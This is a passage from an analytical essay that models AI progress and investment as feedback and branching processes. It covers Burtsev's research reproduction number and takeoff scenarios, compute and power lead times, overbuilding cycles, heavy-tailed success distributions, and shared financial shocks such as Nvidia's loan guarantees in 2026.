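Here r is baseline research productivity, which rises with staff and spending. The function f(x) falls as easy improvements run out, and σ is the proportional rate at which it falls as x rises. The last factor is the boost from AI, where Φ depends on capability τ years earlier because a better model takes time to develop and put to use. One more unit of capability would raise Φ by a if all of AI's contributions reached the next model. But some fail evaluation or wait for human review, so only a fraction χ reaches it, and Φ rises by χa.

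Suppose a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. Research is now harder, which slows progress in proportion to σξ. After τ years the better AI speeds progress up in proportion to χaξ. If v is the current speed of progress, the lead changes according to

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ).

The lead grows if χa exceeds σ and shrinks if it is smaller. Burtsev therefore defines the reproduction number as

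R = χa/σ.

This threshold concerns acceleration, unlike the threshold for m.

Substituting ξ = e^(λt) gives λ + vσ = vχa × e^(−λτ), which rearranges to

R × e^(−λτ) × 1/(1 + λ/(vσ)) = 1.

This has the same form as the delay equation for investment, with R in place of m. The delay consists of the development time τ plus a random wait with an average of 1/(vσ), which is also the time in which research becomes about 2.7 times as hard. Close to the threshold, λ is therefore approximately R − 1 divided by the average delay:

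λ ≈ (R − 1)/(τ + 1/(vσ)).

Burtsev's approximation, vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ), is almost identical when R is near one. As research gets faster, the random wait shrinks towards zero and λ approaches ln R/τ. More staff and money can bring the research loop closer to this limit, but only a shorter development cycle or a larger R can raise the limit.

With R = 1.2, τ = 0.5 years and Burtsev's starting values of v = 1/24 per year and σ = 2, a small lead doubles every 44 years. It doubles every 6.2 years if research is ten times as fast, and every 2.3 years if research is a hundred times as fast. As research gets faster still, the doubling time approaches 1.9 years. Because the lead grows so slowly at the starting speed, a research loop could pass the threshold long before anyone saw progress speed up.

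### Temporary acceleration

R can fall back below one. In Burtsev's main scenarios, a research paradigm has a capability limit at x = 1. Because σ = 2/(1 − x), progress gets harder without bound as capability approaches that limit, and R eventually falls to zero however strong the feedback is. A new architecture or scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

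The scenarios place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at x = 0.5, and superintelligence at x = 0.8. They differ only in a, the strength of the feedback. The fraction χ rises from a half towards one as AI improves, and the delay is six months in every scenario. In the table, the peak values of R come from Burtsev's formulas, and the times, in years from 2026, come from his simulations.

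| Scenario | a | Peak R | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The total amount of feedback affects the dates more than whether R briefly exceeds one. In the smooth-scaling scenario, feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With weak supercriticality, R exceeds one only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback. Lowering a slightly, to 2.8 for example, would keep R below one throughout and change these dates only a little.

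The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, which is broadly in line with expert surveys. He treats a six-month delay as plausible. He has no direct estimates of how strong the feedback is, how quickly χ rises or how quickly research gets harder. The positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are also illustrative.

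### Networks of laboratories

Laboratories learn from one another's papers, software and former employees, so one laboratory's progress can speed up another's research. Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix. Each entry is the gain one laboratory receives from another, or from itself, divided by σ, the hardness of the receiving laboratory's research. The network as a whole passes the threshold when the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one.

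For example, suppose two laboratories each have R = 0.7 on their own and each receives a further 0.4 from the other. An equal lead in both is then multiplied by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each generation, although neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone. Burtsev proves the network condition only for the case without delays. But because all the transfers are positive, delays change the pace and not the threshold, as in a single loop.

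He simulates three networks with illustrative inputs:

- Closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. With a delay of 0.3 years, AGI takes 10.4 years and superintelligence another 6.1.
- In an open ecosystem, three laboratories below the threshold share a lot. They put in 20 per cent less research effort than the closed laboratories and have a delay of half a year. AGI takes 9.8 years and superintelligence another 2.8.
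- Under global competition, rival blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the closed laboratories but share unevenly, with a delay of one year. AGI takes 9.0 years and superintelligence another 4.5.

Global competition reaches AGI first because of its extra effort, but the open ecosystem has the shortest interval between AGI and superintelligence. The simulations vary effort, sharing and delay together, so they do not isolate the effect of any one.

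Burtsev also considers a hardware shortage, assuming that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. In the weak scenario, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If, when the AGI software is ready, the world has eight times the computing power AGI needs, the supply reaches the level needed for superintelligence in 10.1 years and causes no delay. If the world has only twice what AGI needs, this takes 15.6 years, so hardware delays superintelligence.

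### How long chips, data centres and power take

The slow loop depends on construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, written in 2025, estimates how long it takes companies to obtain computing power on different scales:

| Main step | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
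| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in computing power adds a year to the lead time. Epoch AI calculates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips at OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035. In the delay equation, a longer delay slows growth even if the multiplier, m, stays constant. At m = 1.5, investment doubles every 1.7 years with a one-year delay, but every 5.1 years once a hundredfold increase in computing power has lengthened the delay to three years.

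The largest projects do not yet show this slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites Epoch AI follows, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Many of these dates are estimates that Epoch AI infers from satellite images and permits, normally assuming 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre.

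The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the previous year's outlook, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

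Electrical equipment now has some of the longest delays. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, gives lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the turbine maker had a 116-gigawatt backlog in July and was taking reservations for 2031 delivery. Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years now looks optimistic for a data centre that needs its own new gas plant.

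Connecting to the grid is not a quick alternative. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the number of planned data centres is straining regulators and holding up grid connections. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an estimate that the power going to American data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, compared with 2 per cent for grid capacity. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told her that 50 to 60 per cent of projects would probably overrun the one to two years that developers expect. Local opposition may add to the delays, since voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late.

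Construction time is only part of the delay before revenue can be reinvested. If a data centre takes two years to build and then earns evenly for four, the average dollar of revenue arrives four years after the spending. With that delay and m = 1.1, investment would double only every 29 years. Companies can shorten the wait by renting compute at short notice, but renting costs more and so leaves less revenue to reinvest.

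Investor confidence responds with a much shorter delay, since a new AI model can attract capital within weeks. Spending can therefore grow much faster than one would expect from construction times. But the same investors can withdraw just as quickly, while orders they have already financed continue to arrive.

### Overbuilding and collapse

Long delays can turn a shortage into a surplus. Suppose customers suddenly want 100 units of computing capacity when only 20 exist. Each year companies replace worn-out equipment and order enough extra to close half of the shortage they see, ignoring what is already on order. If there is a surplus, they replace less.

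With a one-year delay, capacity rises to 60, 80, 90 and 95, and approaches 100 smoothly. With a three-year delay, no new capacity arrives until year three, and in the meantime companies keep ordering for the same shortage. Capacity reaches 100 in year four and 160 in year six, then falls to 55 in year twelve, and another shortage begins. Demand stays constant after the first jump, and a company that knew everyone's orders could avoid the cycle, but competitors rarely have that information.

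*Toward a new AI winter?* produces similar cycles from the interaction of supply x, unmet demand y and investment z:

dx/dt = bz − δx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment adds to supply, which wears out at rate δ. Supply uses up unmet demand at a rate that depends on α. These sales attract new investment, which fades at rate c. Without supply, unmet demand recovers towards the market size u. These letters are separate from those in Burtsev's model.

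The paper does not define a reinvestment multiplier, but its equations contain one. A unit of investment lasts 1/c on average and creates b/c units of supply. When the whole market is still unserved, each of these lasts 1/δ and attracts αu/δ units of new investment. So

m = αbu/(cδ).

With the paper's parameters, investment dies out if m is below one. If m starts between one and about five, investment grows until it has used up enough unmet demand to bring the multiplier down to one, and then settles. If m starts above about five, investment overshoots and cycles indefinitely. Investment and supply each persist for 20 time units on average, so supply keeps growing for a while after unmet demand has started to shrink, even though the equations contain no fixed construction time.

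In a larger version of the model, ten related technologies expand one another's markets, as better chips might create demand for better software. If investment is high or growth spreads easily between technologies, the cycles become irregular, and a tiny difference at the start completely changes their course. Booms and busts generally get larger over time, and demand eventually collapses to zero even though the potential market keeps growing throughout.

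The model gives reason to think such a collapse is possible, but not to predict one. Its parameters illustrate types of behaviour and do not come from AI companies' data, and its time unit does not correspond to months or years. The paper compares the model's irregular cycles with trading in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership), but the match is only visual. The model's basic equations assume that supply uses up demand, which recovers only slowly, but cheaper and better AI might create new uses faster than companies can serve them.

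Some of the risk of overbuilding falls on companies outside the AI industry. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity faced new risk, particularly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, Wilden (2026) warns that electricity companies may invest for customers who never arrive. Makers of turbines and transformers are more cautious and, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, are likely to expand existing factories modestly but build few new ones. Their caution lengthens today's delays, but it also limits how much surplus equipment they could produce if demand fell.

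## When a few large successes carry the process

The survival and size formulas given earlier require a finite variance σ², so they may not apply to AI research, where one invention can lead to thousands of further projects while most lead to none.

### Two portfolios with a multiplier of 1.05

In an even portfolio, each project funds no successor with probability 0.20, one with probability 0.55 and two with probability 0.25. The average is 1.05 successors per project, and a line that starts with one project has a 20 per cent chance of surviving.

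In a skewed portfolio, one project in 100 funds 100 successors, five fund one each and the other 94 fund none. The average is again 105/100 = 1.05 successors per project, but a line started by one project now has only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving.

To survive, the line must first have a big success, and it has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so before it dies out. Even then, each of the hundred new projects has only a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a line that survives, so the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. In the even portfolio, a line with a hundred projects is practically certain to survive. A company that has had one big success is therefore much less safe than its size suggests if the next success is as rare as the first.

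The variance of the skewed portfolio is 99. That is large but finite, so the usual approximation for survival, 2(m − 1)/σ², still works.

### Infinite variance

The approximation fails if the offspring distribution has a heavy enough tail. Suppose the probability that a project funds more than k successors falls like k^(−α) for large k. If α is above 2, the variance is finite. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, because very large successes are too common. If α is 1 or below, the mean is also infinite and no multiplier exists.

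Survival near the threshold follows from the same equation as before, π = 1 − f(1 − π), where π is the survival probability and f the generating function. With finite variance, the right-hand side is approximately mπ − σ²π²/2. With a heavy tail, it is approximately mπ − cπ^α, where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Dividing by π and rearranging gives

π ≈ ((m − 1)/c)^(1/(α − 1)).

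At α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so halving the distance to the threshold cuts the chance of survival to a quarter, whereas with finite variance that chance would only halve. *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks* derives the same exponent for networks in which a few nodes have very many links, where it applies to the share of the network that remains connected when random losses have almost broken it up.

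For α = 1.5, one convenient distribution makes the formula exact:

f(s) = 1 − m(1 − s) + (2/3)(1 − s)^1.5.

At m = 1.05, 62 per cent of projects fund no successor, 5 per cent fund one, 25 per cent fund two, 4 per cent fund three and 4 per cent fund more than three. About one project in 5,300 funds more than a hundred. Raising m increases the share of projects that fund one successor instead of none, but doesn't change the chances of funding two or more.

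| m | Survival, Poisson offspring | Survival, heavy-tailed offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 1.05 | 9.4% | 0.56% |
| 1.10 | 18% | 2.3% |
| 1.20 | 31% | 9% |
| 1.50 | 58% | 56% |

At m = 1.5 the heavy tail makes almost no difference. At m = 1.01 it makes survival nearly ninety times less likely.

### How long lines last and how large they get

At m = 1 every line dies out, but heavy-tailed lines do so much sooner. Slack (1968), in *A branching process with mean one and possibly infinite variance*, studied this case. Cardona-Tobón, Kyprianou and Martín-Chávez (2025), in *Critical non-local spatial branching processes with infinite variance conditioned on survival*, describe his result and credit Zolotarev with earlier work on similar processes in continuous time. In the notation used here, the probability of surviving n generations falls roughly like

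n^(−1/(α − 1)).

The survival probability Q falls by about cQ^α in each generation. With finite variance, the decrease is proportional to Q², which is smaller than cQ^α when Q is small, so after n generations Q has fallen only like 1/n.

In the example with α = 1.5, Q is approximately 9/n². After 100 generations, 0.08 per cent of lines survive, compared with 3.7 per cent in the earlier example, where each project funds zero, one or two successors. The expected number of projects stays at one in both cases, so the surviving lines in the heavy-tailed example average about 1,300 projects each, compared with 27 in the earlier one.

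Few surviving lines are close to that average size. Vatutin and Dyakonova (2026) give the limiting distribution of survivors' sizes in *Population size of critical Galton-Watson processes under small deviations and infinite variance*. At α = 1.5, the distribution implies that almost half of the survivors have less than a tenth of the average number of projects, compared with only about 10 per cent when the variance is finite. They also prove that when an old line is unusually small, all its current projects descend from one comparatively recent project.

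The total number of projects in a line also follows a power law at m = 1. Its generating function h satisfies h(s) = s f(h(s)), so c(1 − h)^α ≈ 1 − s when s is close to one. Fleischmann, Vatutin and Wachtel (2006) use this equation in *Critical Galton-Watson processes* to prove that the probability of a total of at least n projects falls roughly like n^(−1/α). In the example, 2.3 per cent of lines reach a hundred projects and 0.1 per cent reach ten thousand. With Poisson offspring, the figures were 8 and 0.8 per cent. Heavy tails make large totals rarer at the threshold because most lines end before they have a large success.

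Far enough below the threshold, one huge success produces a huge total by itself, so the probability of a large total still falls only as a power of the total's size. With Poisson offspring and m below one, that probability eventually falls exponentially.

Seismologists use a branching process of this kind, in which each earthquake can trigger aftershocks that trigger more. *Power Law Distributions of Offspring and Generation Numbers in Branching Models* derives the same two exponents and finds that the preferred settings of a standard aftershock model imply infinite variance.

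### A record that looks subcritical

A heavy-tailed programme usually looks worse than it is. In the example with m = 1.05, only one project in 5,300 has more than a hundred successors, but these projects contribute 0.057 to the average. Without them the average is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. A funder who has backed a thousand projects has an 83 per cent chance of never having seen a project that large.

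Suppose the funder estimates m by averaging the number of successors over those thousand projects. The estimate falls below one 6 per cent of the time with Poisson offspring and 47 per cent of the time with the heavy-tailed offspring, so in the heavy-tailed case it is almost useless for telling which side of the threshold the programme is on. More generally, at α = 1.5 about two-thirds of large samples have an average below the true mean, and the averages of the remaining third are far enough above it to balance the shortfall.

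One new success can change the estimate substantially. If the thousandth project funds 500 successors, the estimate rises by about 0.5, and an observer might conclude that the programme had changed even though the probabilities had stayed the same. This is a serious problem for estimating m from the history of AI, because a few decades may contain too few major successes to average over.

### Superspreading

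Epidemiologists face a milder form of the same problem. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) argues that the average number of infections per infected person, R₀, can hide large differences between people. In the SARS outbreak, for example, some patients infected unusually many others.

The same pattern appeared with COVID-19. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fits a branching process to counts of imported and local cases in different countries. At an R₀ of 2.5, the estimates suggest that about 10 per cent of infected people caused 80 per cent of further infections. A review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found that 21 of 26 later studies reported significant variation of this kind, with between 1 and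 38 per cent of people causing 80 per cent of infections.

The effect on survival is large even though R₀ is far above one. Under the COVID-19 estimates (a negative binomial distribution with dispersion parameter 0.1), 72 per cent of infected people infect nobody, and a single imported case has only a 14 per cent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With Poisson offspring and the same R₀, the chance would be 89 per cent.

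The fitted distribution is unequal, but its variance is finite, at 65, and the probability of infecting n people falls exponentially for large n. The same data left the average, R₀, uncertain, with plausible values from 1.4 to 12. Counting the AI programmes that took off and those that died out might likewise show how skewed the outcomes are without determining m.

### Do AI successes have a heavy tail?

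Success can be highly concentrated even when its variance is finite. In the skewed portfolio, which has finite variance, the top 1 per cent of projects account for 95 per cent of all successors. Under a pure power law with α = 1.5, which has infinite variance, they account for 22 per cent. Whether the variance is infinite depends on how quickly successes become rarer as they get larger. It is infinite if each doubling in size, without limit, makes them less than four times rarer.

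The best evidence on AI research comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations, measured how much computing power each innovation saved, and extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. Together with estimates from other research, this accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012:

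| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers in place of LSTMs, an older type of neural network | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Most of the smaller innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. For example, a newer activation function, the formula that determines a unit's output, gave a factor of 1.17. Combined innovations also improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate effects. For four later improvements to the transformer, that product was 3.6, but the combined improvement was only 1.3.

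The exact gains are uncertain. A 25 per cent change in the assumed difference between how transformers and LSTMs improve with scale moves the estimated total gain from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, if the extrapolation starts from the measured results. The two largest innovations account for most of the progress in both cases. An earlier estimate put the total at 22,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues list many small, unmeasured innovations as one possible explanation for the gap.

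These results show strong inequality, but they can't establish a heavy tail. The list has only about ten innovations, far too few to estimate α, and it leaves out the ideas that failed. Computing power saved is also a different quantity from the number of further projects an idea leads to.

The experiments, however, conflict with the basic branching model's assumption that each project's number of successors is independent of everyone else's. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy level of performance, 29-fold at a harder one and, by extrapolation, 77-fold with the computing power typical of 2017. An innovation's value therefore depends on how much companies later spend on computing power. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an innovation of this kind may look modest in small tests. A funder could therefore fail to recognise the decisive success in its portfolio.

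In venture capital, too, a few investments often earn most of the profit. This inequality alone does not determine α. A fund's return also measures what its investors earned, rather than how much further AI investment the companies it funded brought about.

The concentration of AI revenue in a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is even weaker evidence of a heavy tail. Their size is the result of many rounds of investment, and luck repeated over many rounds can produce a few very large companies without a heavy tail. In the earlier example with m = 1, no project funds more than two successors, yet after 100 generations all the remaining projects belong to fewer than 4 per cent of the lines.

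### When the size of the market matters

No project can attract more money than exists, so the variance of real returns is always finite. This is a valid objection to assuming infinite variance, but a limit on the size of successes changes the chance of survival only if the limit is low enough.

To see when it matters, we can take the heavy-tailed projects with m = 1.05 and cap the number of successors, counting any larger number as the cap. The last column of the table gives the estimate from the finite-variance formula, 2(m − 1)/σ².

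| Maximum number of successors | m | Survival | Finite-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 100 | 1.012 | 0.35% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 1.038 | 0.56% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 1.046 | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| No maximum | 1.050 | 0.56% | 0 |

A cap of 1,000 leaves survival unchanged because a success of that size already makes the line almost certain to survive. Further successors raise the average but barely improve the line's chance of survival. The cap starts to matter at around 1/π, here 178 successors. If the cap is below about 57, m falls below one and the line is certain to die out.

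The finite-variance formula works well with a cap of 100, but with a cap of 10,000 its estimate is less than a quarter of the true value. The variance rises with the cap, from 7.5 to 24 to 75 in the three middle rows, although survival hardly changes. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) gives the formula assuming that the average cube of the number of successors stays bounded as m approaches one. A fixed cap guarantees this, but the higher the cap, the closer m must be to one before the formula becomes accurate.

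Caps also matter more near the threshold. With m = 1.01 before the cap, a maximum of 1,000 successors would lower m by 0.012, to just below one, making extinction certain. The same cap made no difference to survival at m = 1.05.

The maximum number of successors also depends on the project's size. If the largest possible success led to $1 trillion of further AI investment, a $10 million research project could have up to 100,000 successors of its own size, but a $10 billion data centre could have at most 100. Infinite variance may therefore be a reasonable approximation for small research projects, but not for large data centres.

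## Why shared shocks matter more than independent luck

The formulas for survival and size describe research programmes that start with one project or a few dozen. The AI industry has many thousands, which is the most serious objection to modelling the whole industry as a branching process. If each project's luck is independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out across that many projects.

Suppose the industry starts with 10,000 projects, m = 1 and σ² = 1. Each generation adds about 10,000 to the variance, so after 20 generations the standard deviation is √200,000, or about 447 projects, which is about 4.5 per cent of the average total. For a programme that starts with a single project, the standard deviation over the same period is 4.5 times the average size. At $10 million each, 10,000 projects cost $100 billion, far less than the largest technology companies now spend in a year. The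 real industry is therefore equivalent to more than 10,000 such projects, and independent luck should matter even less.

### Four premises

The argument from a multiplier near one to a wide spread of outcomes needs four further premises:

- Projects succeed or fail independently of one another.
- They all have the same size and the same offspring distribution.
- The multiplier m stays constant from one generation to the next.
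- There are few projects.

These four assumptions are tolerable for a start-up's first projects, but all of them are false for the AI industry. The industry has many projects, which by itself would make its path almost completely predictable to anyone who knew m. But the other three false assumptions hide sources of variance, because projects depend on the same lenders and chip makers, a handful of companies do most of the spending, and m rises and falls with the state of the world. AI investment may therefore be as unpredictable as the simple model implies, but for different reasons, most of which apply whether or not m is close to one.

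### One multiplier for everyone

*On Branching Processes in Random Environments* (Smith and Wilkinson, 1969) lets the multiplier change from one generation to the next. Each generation has a randomly chosen environment, which sets the offspring distribution for every individual alive at the time. Individuals still reproduce independently within that generation, but a bad environment lowers the expected number of offspring for all of them.

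If the multipliers in successive generations are m₁, m₂, and so on, a process that starts with N projects has an expected size of

N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

after n generations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many generations the average of log m approaches its expected value. The threshold is therefore no longer an average multiplier of one. Smith and Wilkinson prove that the process dies out with certainty if the mean of log m is zero or below. If it is above zero the process can survive, provided that generations in which almost every individual fails are rare enough.

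Suppose a generation lasts one year, and m is 1.3 in good years and 0.77 in bad years, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.035, but a bad year cancels a good one because 0.77 is about 1/1.3. The logarithm of m is either +0.26 or −0.26, so the logarithm of the industry's size is a random walk with no drift. After 20 years its standard deviation is 0.26 × √20 = 1.17, a factor of e^1.17 = 3.2 in size. An industry that starts with 10,000 projects would then have about 32,000 after one standard deviation of good luck, or about 3,100 after one of bad luck.

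The sharing is what makes the difference. If every project tossed its own coin between 1.3 and 0.77 each year, the process would be an ordinary branching process with m = 1.035:

| After 20 years, from 10,000 projects | A coin for each project | One coin for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Median size | about 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 4% | 160% |
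| Chance of having shrunk | almost none | 41% |

When a single coin toss decides each year for the whole industry, only a quarter of possible histories end above the average, because a few long runs of good years pull the average up. With an average multiplier of 1.035, the industry doubles on average, but in most histories it does not double.

If the shared multiplier has a standard deviation of s, its average must exceed about 1 + s²/2 before the typical history shows growth. This threshold is 1.005 for s = 0.1 and 1.035 for the example, where s is 0.265. An estimate of m averaged over good and bad years can therefore be above one even when the industry is exactly critical in its long-run behaviour.

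### Why size gives no protection

Kessler and Shnerb (2023), in *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*, make the same distinction for animal populations. The effect of independent luck grows only with the square root of a population's size, as in Feller's equation, but the effect of a changing environment is usually proportional to the size itself. For N projects, the variance of the next generation is

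Nσ² + N²s²,

where the first term comes from independent luck and the second from the shared multiplier. The two are equal when N = σ²/s². With σ² = 1 and s = 0.265, that is only 14 projects. At 10,000 projects, independent luck has a standard deviation of 1 per cent per generation and the shared multiplier one of about 26 per cent. Even a shared shock of 1 per cent would match the luck of all 10,000 projects combined.

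Size still protects against extinction, so the danger for the industry as a whole is a long slump. Even twenty bad years in a row, which have a probability of about one in a million, would leave about 50 of the 10,000 projects.

How long conditions last matters as much as how bad they are. In one of Kessler and Shnerb's models, the environment stays in one of two states for a fixed time before it can change. If good or bad conditions in the example lasted four years at a time, twenty years would contain five independent draws, and one standard deviation would be a factor of about 10 instead of 3.2. If good years tended to follow bad ones, for instance because postponed orders came back, the factor would be smaller than 3.2.

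Nobody has measured s for AI investment. The figures of 1.3 and 0.77 are invented. The spending totals since 2023 come from an unbroken boom, so they don't show what a bad year would look like.

### Which shocks AI companies share

Credit is the clearest case. 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Goldman Sachs analysis, compares the extra yield borrowers must offer to sell new bonds. In early November 2026 it averaged about 0.18 percentage points for AI-related deals and less than 0.07 for others. AI-related deals had averaged about 0.08 since the start of 2025. So investors were charging AI borrowers more as a group, in addition to any premium for the risks of each company. The amount is small. An extra 0.1 points on a $10 billion bond costs $10 million a year, which is unlikely to stop a data centre. Weak borrowers face far worse terms. Minevich (2026),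 in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, notes that the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, passed 16 per cent in October.

Power supply and local politics can also hit many projects at once. Goldman Sachs thinks that Democratic victories in state and local elections could lead to moratoria affecting about 45 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity. On 5 November, within days of the vote, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connects the fall in AI shares to voters' support for limits on data centres. AI shares had already been swinging for months on fears that expensive borrowing would slow construction, according to Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026).

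Export rules affect developers less uniformly. A ban on selling advanced chips to one country lowers the multiplier for every developer there, but it may leave more chips for developers elsewhere. Technical discoveries can also be shared shocks, and they are the main source of good ones. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every laboratory could then build on it. If a company keeps a discovery secret, the effect is closer to independent luck, and may even reduce rivals' returns.

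Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, suggest that AI cash flows may be "highly systematic", so investors cannot escape the risk by holding many different AI companies. They name the investment cycle, energy prices and concentration in a few very large firms as possible causes. But they also argue for treating chips, cloud computing, data centres, models and applications as separate segments, because one can be in trouble while another has solid earnings. The funding figures support this separation. Minevich puts global AI funding at $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $103 billion in the third, yet the largest technology companies' capital spending was still growing fast. Treating projects as independent therefore understates how much risk they share, but applying a single multiplier to the whole industry overstates it.

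### Nvidia's guarantees in November 2026

Suppose Nvidia backs much of other companies' borrowing, and its chief executive resigns unexpectedly. The resignation would not change how many chips customers want or how well the chips work, but it would matter to those other companies because their borrowing depends on Nvidia.

Gioino (2026), in *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was*, describes how CoreWeave, Nebius and similar companies borrow to buy Nvidia's chips, then rent out the computing power. In July Nvidia began offering to rent back capacity they could not sell, so that banks would be more willing to lend. It later joined a $500 billion financing platform, of which it may guarantee up to $125 billion. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders such as Blackstone accept a lower interest rate because of this backing. If lenders came to trust Nvidia's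 promises less, they would charge all these borrowers more at once, including those whose own business was going well.

Share prices on the day of the resignation are weak evidence for this mechanism. CoreWeave fell by about 9 per cent, but this reversed less than half of the previous day's 25 per cent rise. Nebius fell by 16 per cent, but it had also published a disappointing forecast.

Huang's return on 23 November gives a cleaner test, in which news about one man's job moved the value of a whole group of companies. Nvidia's shares rose by 31 per cent, and about a quarter of its market value that day came after the announcement, according to Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) lists four other companies in AI computing, including CoreWeave and Dell, that gained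 between 20 and 24 per cent. The S&P 500 rose by 4.3 per cent.

These were movements in share prices, though, and m measures investment. Eleven days of doubt probably changed few construction plans. If the doubt had lasted a year, lenders could have refused to refinance old loans, and the loss of confidence would then have lowered the multiplier.

### The effective number of independent units

Common lenders and suppliers matter even when the link between any two projects is weak. Suppose there are N projects, and the numbers of successors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average number of successors is then

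σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ².

More projects shrink the first term but not the second. The industry is as unpredictable as one with

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent projects, and this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by comparing two projects, 10,000 projects are equivalent to 99. The spread after 20 generations rises from 4.5 to about 45 per cent, if each generation brings new shocks.

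A common guarantor creates this kind of correlation while making each borrower look safer. Creditors have noticed the risk moving to Nvidia, the guarantor here. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, reports that in July the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record 0.82 per cent of the amount insured. *The Physics of Small Reinvestment* identifies common cloud providers, data-centre developers and refinancing dates as other hidden links. Because of these links, companies that seem independent in calm times can run short of money together.

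Concentration reduces the effective number further, even without shared shocks. If a million equal firms each had independent shocks of 12 per cent a year, total output would vary by only 0.012 per cent. But real economies have a few very large firms. To account for this, Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, multiplies the volatility of a typical firm by the square root of the sum of squared shares, where each firm's share is its sales divided by GDP. For the United States in 2008 that root was 5.3 per cent, which gives a volatility of 0.63 per cent, about fifty times as much. He finds that shocks specific to the largest 100 firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in American output growth.

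The calculation assumes that a firm's percentage volatility does not fall as it grows. Gabaix gives the example of Walmart. If it doubles its number of shops, company-wide shocks affect the new shops as well as the old ones, so the new shops do not act as a second, independent Walmart. The same presumably holds for an AI company whose thousand projects depend on one budget, one chief executive and one family of models.

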